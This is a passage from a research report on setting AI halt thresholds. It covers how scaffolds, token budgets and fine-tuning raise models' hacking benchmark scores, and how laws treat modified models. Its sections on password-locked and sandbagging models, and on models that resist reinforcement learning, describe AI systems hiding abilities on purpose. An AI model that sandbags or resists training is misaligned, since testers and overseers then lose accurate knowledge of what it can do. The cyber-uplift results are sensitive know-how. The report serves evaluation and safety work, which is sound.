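| More rounds per attempt (20 → 30) | 1 | 16.2 → 15.1 | Gains end at 40 rounds, after 2.5 hours |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | 10 | 16.2 → 6.7 | Up to 15 attempts |
| Rewriting the workflow | 1 | 16.2 → 13.2 | About 3 rewrites |
| Self-training | 1 | 16.2 → 16.8 | One round of training, 7.1 hours |

The first two methods only add computing time. Extra rounds helped less than one might expect. Fewer attempts ran out of rounds, but more ended with the model writing replies in a format the scaffold couldn't read.

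The model rewrites its prompt by reading the record of its last failed attempt and adding a few lines of advice to itself, including one thing to stop doing and up to three to try. Wei and colleagues consider this the most dangerous of the five methods because it searches more efficiently than plain repetition, but the measured advantage was small. After five attempts, the agent with rewritten prompts had solved about one more task than the agent that simply tried again, and after ten attempts it had solved 0.3 more. Most of the headline gain therefore comes from making many attempts.

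Workflow rewriting is the method that most resembles what scaffold engineers do, and here the model did it alone. A workflow is the sequence of steps that the agent goes through in each round. The procedure is:

1. The model receives a description of the agent's software and a list of the workflows tried so far, each with its score on the 54 practice tasks.
2. It writes new code for the part of the scaffold that runs one round. The code may, for example, ask the model for several replies and keep one of them.
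3. The researchers' program runs the new workflow on the practice tasks and adds the workflow and its score to the list.
4. The cycle repeats, and the best workflow goes on to the test tasks.

The model had no outside help with the puzzles, but people designed the search and supplied a list of common coding mistakes to avoid. After two rewrites, the agent solved about 63 percent of the test tasks in one attempt, up from 55 percent, and failures caused by unreadable replies disappeared. Seven more rewrites brought no improvement, and scores varied a lot from one rewrite to the next, because a single success rate gives the model little information about what to change. Even so, unlike the larger gains from repeated attempts, the 8-point gain on the first attempt would carry over to live targets.

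Self-training is the only one of the five methods that changes the weights. The researchers collected 33 successful attempts at the practice tasks and fine-tuned the model on them. They report that after five passes over this data, the model beat the original on the test tasks for every number of attempts. But the appendix lists slightly more unsolved tasks after training than before, so the size and even the direction of the effect are in doubt. Training for ten passes made the model more likely to repeat itself and worsened its results when it had many attempts.

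None of the methods can make up for a model that is much too weak. On two harder sets, the agent solved only about 6 of 200 puzzles and 3 of 40 in one attempt, and raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds hardly changed the results. The study shows that an unskilled attacker can get a real improvement for $36. However, its percentages come from one small model on easy puzzles, and an attacker who could download a better scaffold could start from that instead.

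### Other same-model comparisons in security

Several teams have tested one model in a simple scaffold and then in a better one.

| Test | Model | Simple scaffold | Better scaffold | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naptime: exploiting memory errors (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | Average score 0.20 out of 1 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Turtayev and colleagues: high-school puzzles (2024) | GPT-4o | 43 of 85 | 79 of 85 | 10 with the simple scaffold, 5 with the better one |
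| Incalmo: simulated networks (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 5 |
| depthfirst: CyberGym practice tasks | GPT-5 | About 30% | About 51% | Not stated |

The two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because their models are obsolete and their tasks are far too easy for current models, but they showed how misleading a bad set-up can be. Meta had tested models on small programs with memory errors and concluded that none did well. Its prompt required the model to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to 1.00, but that compares one attempt with twenty. With twenty attempts on both sides, the score still rose fivefold.

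On a second group of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.42 to 0.76 with twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of these programs contained an unintended, much easier way to crash them. After they removed it, the scores were 0.32 and 0.55, so about a third of the apparent gain from the scaffold had come from a flaw in the test.

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, used the same puzzle collection as Wei and colleagues. Their headline result was 81 of 85 tasks, with OpenAI's o1-preview doing the planning for GPT-4o. The table gives the 79 tasks that GPT-4o solved when it also did the planning. Few of the changes were sophisticated. Making the model's replies follow a fixed format added 8 tasks, installing extra software packages added 3, and raising the limit from 10 turns to 30 added 4. Some of the puzzles may have been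 in the training data, since an agent told to submit answers without solving anything got 9 right. This would inflate both scores, though not necessarily the difference between them.

### When the scaffold does part of the hacking

Incalmo produced the largest gain, but its scaffold is the most unusual. Singer and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, which nobody defends. They count an attack as successful if it reaches at least one important file or machine in any of five tries. In Incalmo, the model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of typing commands. Ordinary programs written by people then carry out the tasks, finding known weaknesses and picking matching attacks from a library.

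Incalmo's five broad tasks mattered most to its results. With all of Incalmo in place, each of ten models succeeded on between six and nine of ten networks. Without the broad tasks, none succeeded on any network, even though they could still use the underlying low-level actions. Without the services that track what the agent has learned, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The choice of model made much less difference than the broad tasks did, and small models in Incalmo did better than large ones with a command line.

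Singer and colleagues also tried replacing the five hand-written programs with agents based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system failed on all three networks they tried when they replaced all five, but it could still succeed when they replaced only one, depending on which one. Much of the ability to carry out the attack was therefore in the scaffold and came from the people who wrote it.

For a threshold, this result is evidence about the model, because an attacker with Sonnet 4 and Incalmo can do things that an attacker with Sonnet 4 alone can't. But the gain depends on somebody writing and maintaining about 8,000 lines of specialized code, and it covers only the attacks in the library. Anthropic notes that some of the tools were built for these test scenarios, and that attackers would need new ones to threaten real networks. The rise from 3 networks to 37 is therefore a poor guide to what a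 general-purpose scaffold would add, though it is a fairly good warning of what a skilled team could add on purpose.

### The rise from 28 to 53 percent on CyberGym

*CyberGym* (2025) presents 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. depthfirst reports that its system scored about 53 percent, compared with about 28 percent for the best earlier result.

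The 28 percent came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while depthfirst's final system used GPT-5. On depthfirst's 50 practice tasks, its starting agent solved about 22 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and 30 percent with GPT-5, so changing the model added about 8 points. Improving the scaffold while keeping GPT-5 added another 21. Better prompts raised the score to almost 38 percent, the ability to inspect a running program to 41, a separate agent for that inspection to 48, and further subagents to 51.

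The engineers measured these steps on the same 50 tasks they were studying as they worked, so no single step is reliable. A difference of 3 points is only one or two tasks. The final 53 percent is more reliable because it comes from about 1,320 other tasks. But depthfirst gives no result for its simple GPT-5 agent on those tasks, so the gain for a fixed model on the larger set is unknown. The company sells security agents and designed this one for CyberGym. It also ran the agent in the same environment as the target program, which gave the agent information that the standard test withholds. A real attacker studying open-source software would have that information too, so the change is fair for estimating risk, but it makes the score hard to compare with others.

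### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

Soon after depthfirst's test, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a score of 50 percent on CyberGym, nearly matching a specialized system built around an older model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded on a minority of the networks from the Incalmo study using only standard open-source tools. In a comparison published by Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5 with those tools stopped before it had found a target. Incalmo's toolkit chose the weakness and attack automatically, whereas Sonnet 4.5 recognized the vulnerable software and identified its weaknesses itself. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for testing network attacks, also accepts that a minimal scaffold may be enough for the strongest models, though not for models in general.

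This evidence could mean that models gradually learn to do what scaffolds once did for them, in which case gains from scaffolds will shrink. depthfirst favors the view that model and scaffold improvements add up, so that its system would do better still with Opus 4.5, but it reports no test of this. The 50 percent result doesn't show which view is right either, because Anthropic's own scaffolds had also been improving. Anthropic had credited better scaffolding for part of Sonnet 4.5's earlier score.

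Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA tasks, which don't test hacking, with three attempts at each task. He had published his predictions beforehand, including that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a connection error.

| Model | Easier tasks (points) | Harder tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
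| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (largest) | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier tasks but failed on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most, going from 56 to 84 percent. The scaffold made little difference to GPT-5.5 at either level. Starace concludes that the effect varies by model family and can't be relied on to shrink as models improve.

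The simple loop had no text editor and a different web tool from the other scaffolds. The two elaborate scaffolds had the same tools as each other and helped Opus about equally, so tools may explain much of the 28 points. This weakens the case that structure helps strong models, but it matters little for a halt, because people could still improve tools during one. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies. A planning scaffold may partly substitute for that reasoning, so it might add less in normal use.

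Other comparisons outside security give similar results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that switching scaffolds lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 by 34 points each on a small set of software engineering tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined 18 models on several agent tests and found that, after allowing for cost, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. Both analyses use data from the same public leaderboard, and in both the weaker scaffold is often a general-purpose one that may suit the tests badly. Someone planning a margin wants to know how much a model would gain from improving a scaffold that is already good.

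*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) found that, in every benchmark it reviewed, the gap between a model alone and the same model in an agent scaffold was larger than the gap between successive generations of models. The same caution applies here, because a model in use during a halt already has a scaffold, so the first and largest part of the gain has already happened.

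Much of the conflicting evidence fits together if the gain depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. A model that is too weak can't operate a complicated scaffold. In Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo went only from 0.19 to 0.21 on the tasks where GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.20 to 1.00. Incalmo is an exception because its human-written programs did the parts that weak models couldn't. A model that already solves a task in a simple loop gains nothing from a better scaffold, which would explain Opus's results on the easier GAIA tasks. The gains come in between, where the model has most of the skills a task requires but keeps losing track of what it is doing. As models improve, old scaffolds become unnecessary on old tests, and the gains move to harder tasks.

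If this is right, we learned little from a new model matching an old scaffold on CyberGym. A halt fixes Heron's weights, so Heron can't absorb what a scaffold adds. The important question is how much a later scaffold would add to Heron on tasks near the threshold. A tester should measure the scaffold's effect on those tasks, even if its effect on last year's tests has vanished.

### Separating the model's share from the scaffold's

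The simplest way to divide the credit uses four scores, for an old and a new model, each in an old and a new scaffold. Call the models *w*₀ and *w*₁ and the scaffolds *h*₀ and *h*₁, and keep the budget constant. The quantity

*I* = *s*(*w*₁, *h*₁) − *s*(*w*₀, *h*₁) − *s*(*w*₁, *h*₀) + *s*(*w*₀, *h*₀)

measures how much the scaffold's effect depends on the model. If *I* is zero, the two contributions simply add up. Otherwise no single number is "the scaffold's share", since the answer depends on which model one asks about.

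depthfirst published three of the four scores for its practice tasks, namely 22 percent for Sonnet 4.5 in the simple agent, 30 for GPT-5 in the same agent, and 51 for GPT-5 in the final system. The score for Sonnet 4.5 in the final system is missing. If it were 43 percent, *I* would be zero and the scaffold would be worth 21 points to both models. If it were 25 percent, the scaffold would be worth only 3 points to Sonnet, and the company would have built something that works mainly with GPT-5.

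Even four scores may not be enough, because a developer can train a model inside its own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this is one reason Claude models do so well in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although their data can't confirm it. The weights of such a model partly encode how the scaffold works. An outside tester who uses a neutral scaffold will underestimate the model, and one who uses the developer's scaffold may attribute to it a gain that came from training. A scaffold that calls a second model, as the one with o1-preview did, raises a similar problem, because some of the skill comes from the second model's weights.

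Published scores often omit the details needed to tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares CyberGym scores that developers reported for their closed models with scores for open models that all ran in Claude Code, so a difference between the two groups could come from the models or the scaffolds. The results table in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) is more useful because it lists the model and scaffold for each score and includes a column for network access. Network access matters because the vulnerabilities in CyberGym are public, and an agent that is online may be able to look them up.

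For a threshold decision, the tester should publish which exact versions of the weights and scaffold it used, the tools and prompts, the budget and number of attempts, and the result for each task. It should report results with at least two scaffolds: a simple one kept the same across models so that they can be compared, and the best one it could find or build, to help judge whether the model is below the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues also recommend taking the best result from several scaffolds when the aim is to find a system's maximum ability.

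It would also help to know how much effort the tester put in, because a low score after an afternoon's work is much weaker evidence of a model's limits than the same score after a month's. Starace points out that METR, an organization that tests AI agents, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models in one of its studies and less on the others.

The speed at which scaffolds improve remains largely unmeasured. Gundlach and colleagues found too little data over time to estimate it. A developer that still has an old model could run it in its release-day scaffold and in the best current one, with the same budget. Heron gained 40 points when it was given a newer program, a new tool and ten times the budget all at once. Running it with the old program and the larger budget would show how many of those points the extra tokens could have produced without a new scaffold.

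## Testing what further training adds to a finished model

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model. Testers still do it because prompts and scaffolds can fail to reveal some of what a model can do, and because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them after release.

### Revealing an ability or adding one

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by adding an ability the model lacked or by revealing one it already had. An existing ability can stay hidden before fine-tuning if the model misreads the answer format, refuses to help, or underperforms on purpose.

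Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to paste a dictionary into the prompt.

Let *s*\*(*w*) be the best score that weights *w* could reach with any reasonable prompt, and let *w*′ be the weights after fine-tuning. With the scaffold and budget held constant, the rise splits into two parts:

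*s*(*w*′) − *s*(*w*) = [*s*\*(*w*) − *s*(*w*)] + [*s*(*w*′) − *s*\*(*w*)]

The first bracket is revealed ability and the second is added ability. Suppose Heron scores 20 percent on release and 55 percent after light fine-tuning, with the threshold at 50. If *s*\* was 52, Heron was already over the threshold on release day and the test failed to detect it, so the rule needs a better test. If *s*\* was 25, the test was nearly right and training added 30 of the 35 points. The rule's writers then have to decide whether the fine-tuned copy still counts as Heron, who is responsible for it, and how much margin to leave for abilities that other people might add through training.

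Nobody knows *s*\* for an ordinary model, because someone may always find a better prompt. Researchers therefore build models in which they deliberately hide an ability.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned strong models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the results with the models' scores when given the password.

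On programming and mathematics, training a model on a single good demonstration for many passes often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorize. Demonstrations from one subject could also recover hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

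Fine-tuning did worse in three situations. Demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability, however many were used. Examples of a task outside the locked set helped little. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning depended on the locked model getting some answers right by itself. It rarely did on mathematics, so there was little to reward.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues followed this up in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models and from *circuit-broken* ones, which have had extra training that scrambles the internal activity behind the hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that fine-tuning worked and steering the model's internal activity did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning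 worked.

Results from 2026 complicate this. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
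| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Attention heads are small components inside the model, and Niyigaba and colleagues chose the ones whose links to related heads weakened most when the model was hiding its ability. On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt. One possible reason is that the demonstrations came from a pool of 400 general-knowledge questions, whereas the locked models, according to Le and colleagues, were hiding hazardous knowledge. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the password-locked base model.

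Le and colleagues had more success with steering than the 2025 study did. They set the model's internal activity to the value it takes when the model answers honestly, rather than pushing it in some direction. This recovered 94 and 99 percent of the hidden performance on the two password-locked Mistral models, but only 44 percent on a Gemma model, and it failed on circuit-broken models. They obtained the honest values by supplying the password, which an outside tester wouldn't have. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that a similar change at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs.

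Models can also learn to resist training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions it would have rewarded. Fine-tuning on good examples soon recovered the hidden capabilities.

### A security test where training did more than reveal

*Sandbagging* means underperforming on a test on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team build five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team try to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly without training access and two with it.

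Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task being tested fully recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't reliably help, and training the models not to refuse had no effect. So a tester who wants to rule out hidden hacking ability needs at least one good solution to a hacking task. Such solutions become harder to get as models overtake the people and older models that could supply them.

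One of the sandbaggers, called Oak, hid its ability only on InterCode CTF, the high-school puzzles from the earlier scaffold tests. The password raised its score by 13 percentage points, but training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. At least 13 of those points were revealed ability, in the notation above. The other 22 or so could be added ability, or ordinary ability that neither the default prompt nor the password brought out. Some may be luck, because the method keeps whichever training pass scores best.

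Honest models also improved after fine-tuning, one by 10 points on difficult science questions, so a large rise doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100 percent because the opponent always played the same way, so copying the demonstrated game was enough to win. A tester can check for such effects by running the same training on a comparable model known to be honest, and by scoring both models on tasks they can't solve by copying the demonstration.

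In models that nobody has deliberately locked, hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these results suggest. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locks follow a simple rule, while real hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

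### Training open-weight models for security work

Developers who want to add hacking ability to a model need examples of successful hacking. According to *SelfOp* (2026), the two usual approaches are fine-tuning on records of a stronger model's work and reinforcement learning on artificial targets. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a stronger model, but it does need a working environment for each vulnerability, and these environments are expensive to build.

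In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated training data without building environments. They collected 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved capture-the-flag tasks. One copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 then played a competitor, while a second copy, which could see the write-up, played the computer and generated plausible output for each command. The second copy could also give hints when the first got stuck. After filtering, this produced 9,464 training examples.

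None of these examples came from the competitions that the test tasks were taken from. Fine-tuning three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on them gave the following success rates with one attempt per task:

| Model size (weights) | High-school tasks (91) | University tasks (192) | Professional tasks (40) | All 323 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 41.8 → 64.8% | 1.6 → 6.3% | 5.0 → 10.0% | 13.3 → 23.2% |
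| 14 billion | 60.4 → 73.6% | 2.6 → 9.9% | 12.5 → 20.0% | 20.1 → 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 65.9 → 82.4% | 4.7 → 13.5% | 5.0 → 17.5% | 22.0 → 33.4% |

The largest model solved 7 professional tasks, up from 2, so that percentage is shaky. The overall rise of 11.4 points, from 71 solved tasks to 108, is more reliable.

This looks more like added than revealed ability, because the gains grew with the amount of training. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the available challenges, it scored slightly below its starting point on the high-school tasks (58.2 percent). With all the challenges, it reached 73.6 percent. Password-locked models, by contrast, often recovered their hidden ability after one demonstration. Some of the gain may still be revealed ability, because the training examples used the same command format as the test scaffold and so partly taught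 the models how to operate it. A 7-billion-parameter model previously trained for software engineering went from 0 to 46.2 percent on the high-school tasks, apparently because it had not been following the instructions at all.

The fine-tuning cost very little. If every example had the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, two passes over the data would come to 620 million tokens. Qwen's developers report training the original models on about 36 trillion, so the fine-tuning used at most about 0.002 percent as many. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that is roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations for the largest model, or a few hundred dollars of rented computing. This excludes the cost of generating the examples, and of producing what they relied on, DeepSeek-V3 and write-ups by thousands of people. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3, so much of its gain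 may have come from that model.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues instead used working environments that software built automatically from 658 old challenges. They trained on 486 successful runs, about a twentieth as many examples as in Cyber-Zero. The gains were nearly as large, at up to 9.9 points, and the best 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.9 percent of the tasks. Checking solutions against a real target may therefore make up for having far fewer of them. Wei and colleagues' self-training, with 33 examples and no stronger teacher, had no clear effect.

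Later work has moved towards reinforcement learning. *Antares* (2026) trains small models to locate vulnerabilities in a codebase, first on examples and then by rewarding success over many steps. Finding a vulnerability is a different skill from exploiting it, and many security tests don't measure the ability to find one because the agent is told where to look.

### When expert training added almost nothing

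OpenAI had far better resources than the Cyber-Zero team but achieved a much smaller gain. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the company tried to make it as dangerous as it could become in the hands of an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning system to train the model on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, giving it a terminal and web access.

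On professional-level tasks, the improvement was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, the model failed every attempt without hints, both before and after training. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but nothing they tried added more than four points.

They suggest that the model had already been trained extensively as an agent, and that its failures were mostly general ones that more hacking practice wouldn't fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too soon. Qwen3 presumably had more left to learn from the same kind of data. If that is right, the score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much training could add, and a tester should also ask what post-training the model has already had.

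The result is not an upper bound on gpt-oss's cyber capability, because the training set was small and contained no real undiscovered flaws, and the scaffold was basic. It is also weak evidence about later open-weight models, which might have the general skills that gpt-oss lacked and so gain more from training on security tasks.

### The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers, as well as outsiders, train finished models further. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed the range The Last Ones in some of its runs. McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to solve both that range and the industrial control range from start to finish.

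Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how training differed between the two sets of weights. The later checkpoint could come from further along the same training run, from extra training on security tasks, or from training for another purpose that happened to help. The amount of compute involved isn't public either, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement was new capability and how much was already present in the earlier checkpoint but hadn't been drawn out. The size of the improvement is also hard to judge without the earlier checkpoint's results on the same tasks at the same budgets.

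The shared name is the practical problem for a threshold, because a certificate that "Claude Mythos Preview" had failed to solve a range would have been true of one set of weights and false of another. A tester can avoid this by adding to the certificate a *cryptographic hash* of the weights, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does.

### How rules treat a modified model

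Lawmakers have mostly used computing power to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The original developer's duty of care would have extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A copy fine-tuned with more operations than that, at a cost above $10 million, would have been a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it would have been its developer.

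The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead set the limit as a share of the original model's training compute. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit for a model in the law's "systemic risk" class is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

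California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The table uses rough figures to compare the experiments with the European limit. The figures for the Oak experiment are based on an assumed 100 passes over a 30,000-token demonstration. For gpt-oss, the imagined attacker's budget is converted to hours on an H100 chip at $2 per hour, then compared with the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI reports for the original training.

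| Experiment | Operations in fine-tuning | Share of original training | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration for Oak | 10¹⁸ | 0.00002% | No |
| CTF-Dojo, 32 billion weights | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% | No |
| Cyber-Zero, 32 billion weights | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% | No |
| gpt-oss, budget of $1–10 million | 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁴ | 24–240% | Depends on the budget |
| Later Mythos Preview checkpoint | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

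Only the gpt-oss attacker might have become a new provider under the European guideline, and training added almost nothing in that experiment. Cyber-Zero, which added 11 points, would have needed about 19,000 times as much compute to reach the European limit. None of the experiments with known or estimated compute figures reached SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning. Their original models were also trained with well under 10²⁶ operations, so neither SB 1047 nor the current California law would have applied to them.

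The outcome would be different if someone fine-tuned a model above 10²⁶ operations as Cyber-Zero did. Under SB 1047, the fine-tuned model would have been a derivative, and the original developer would have kept its duties. That developer would at least have had a reason to test what a little fine-tuning could add before release, although it could do little about copies of an open-weight model afterwards. Under the European guideline, whoever did the fine-tuning would not become a provider. Under the current California law, the running total of operations would still exceed 10²⁶, but the wording is less clear about whether a small outside modification makes someone the developer of a frontier model.

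The European guidelines treat everything a provider does to its own model after the large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A new Mythos checkpoint would therefore not be a new model, and the provider's duties would continue. The California law requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it sets no numerical threshold for what counts as substantial, in computing or in test scores. A checkpoint that newly completes an attack on an industrial control system might well qualify, but someone would have to rerun the test to discover that it could complete the attack.

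## Setting a halt threshold with a margin for later gains

A halt rule that looks only at a finished model's current score will sometimes act too late. With an elicitation margin, the rule becomes:

halt when *S* + *m* ≥ *T*

*S* is the measured score, *T* is the danger level, and *m* is the margin, the gain the rule-maker expects over a given period. All three are measured in percentage points of success rate on the same test. The rule has to state the period, because a model used for two years has more time to improve than one withdrawn after six months.

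Part of the margin makes up for weak testing, since somebody with more tokens or a better scaffold could get a higher score today. The evaluator can measure that part by testing harder, and every point found this way moves from *m* into *S*. The rest of the margin is for scaffolds that nobody has written yet and token budgets that attackers can't yet afford. The rule-maker has to forecast those gains because tests can't fully reveal them.

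### A worked example

AISI illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. Suppose that *T* is 30 percent and that success rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget. Success rises by 25 percentage points as the budget grows 25-fold, or about 1.4 tenfold increases, so the model gains about 18 points per tenfold increase.

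| Tokens per attempt | Measured score *S* | Margin needed for the rule to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 25 points |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 12.5 points |
| 50 million | 30% | None, apart from what is still unknown |

A tester who stops at 2 million tokens and adds no margin will clear this model. Adding 25 points would correctly halt it, but we can choose that margin only because we already know how the model's score rises with more tokens. Another model might also score 5 percent at 2 million tokens but then level off at 8 percent, and the same margin would halt it unnecessarily. Testing at 50 million tokens would distinguish the two models. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, a hundred such runs would cost about $1,000, far less than a mistaken halt.

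More runs also give a more precise estimate of the model's true success rate. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent. With 30 successes in 100 runs, it is about 21 to 40 percent. A cautious rule-maker should use the upper end of the interval as *S*, and so has a good reason to pay for more runs.

Tokens may still get cheaper after the larger test. If the price halves, an attacker can buy twice as many for the same money, which adds about 5 points on this curve. A tenfold fall in price adds 18 points and takes the model to 48 percent, assuming the line stays straight beyond 50 million tokens. If *T* were 50 percent, the model would still be just below it, and a slightly better scaffold could push it above *T*.

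### Why separate margins can't simply be added

Adding separately measured margins for tokens, scaffolds and fine-tuning can give a total that is too large or too small.

Heron, the invented model, went from 20 to 60 percent when it got ten times the tokens together with a newer program and a new tool. On its cost curve, the extra tokens alone raise its score to 40 percent. Suppose the program and tool alone raise it only to 25 percent, because at the old budget Heron runs out of tokens before it can make much use of either. The separate margins are then 20 and 5 points. Adding both to Heron's original score gives 45 percent, which is below the threshold of 50, so Heron passes but later crosses the threshold.

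Another model might also score 20 percent, mainly because it gets stuck repeating itself. With more tokens, it eventually breaks out and reaches 40 percent. A better scaffold also raises its score to 40 percent, by interrupting the repetition. With both improvements it reaches perhaps 42 percent, because they fix the same fault. Adding both 20-point margins to the original score gives 60 percent, so the rule halts a model that would have stayed below 50 percent.

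Both patterns probably occur in practice. In Wei and colleagues' tests, rewriting the workflow eliminated the unreadable replies that had limited the benefit of extra rounds, so the two changes together might well have added more than their separate gains combined. But in password-locked models, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt can each recover the same hidden ability, so adding their gains would count it twice.

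The evaluator should therefore test the improvements together, using the best available scaffold, a large token budget and, if attackers could fine-tune the model, a fine-tuned copy. The resulting score is *S*. The forecast should also be one number that covers all later improvements combined.

### Forecasting the rest

A developer could base its forecast on how much earlier models gained after release. It could take several models from a year ago and test each one twice on tasks near the threshold, first with the best set-up available at its release and then with the best one available now. The difference between the two scores is the gain that a margin set at release should have covered.

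Suppose five old models gained 6, 9, 12, 15 and 24 points, an average of about 13. A margin of 13 points would have been too small for two of the five. If "expected" in the definition of *m* means the average, the margin will therefore often be too small.

How cautious the margin should be depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *p* be the chance that a model crosses the threshold during the period, *L* the cost of leaving such a model alone, and *K* the cost of a halt that turns out to be unnecessary. Halting is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *K*, which means when

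*p* > *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as an unnecessary halt, the rule should take effect whenever *p* is above 10 percent, and *m* is the gain that one model in ten exceeds. People will disagree about *K* and *L*, but any margin implies a ratio between them, and it is better to state that ratio openly.

Five models are too few to estimate a gain that occurs in one model in ten. Past gains may also underestimate future ones, because newer models benefit more from large token budgets. There is also little data on how quickly scaffolds improve. The forecast is likely to remain the least reliable number in the rule for some time, which is another reason to keep it as small as possible by testing thoroughly.

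### Compute-equivalent gain

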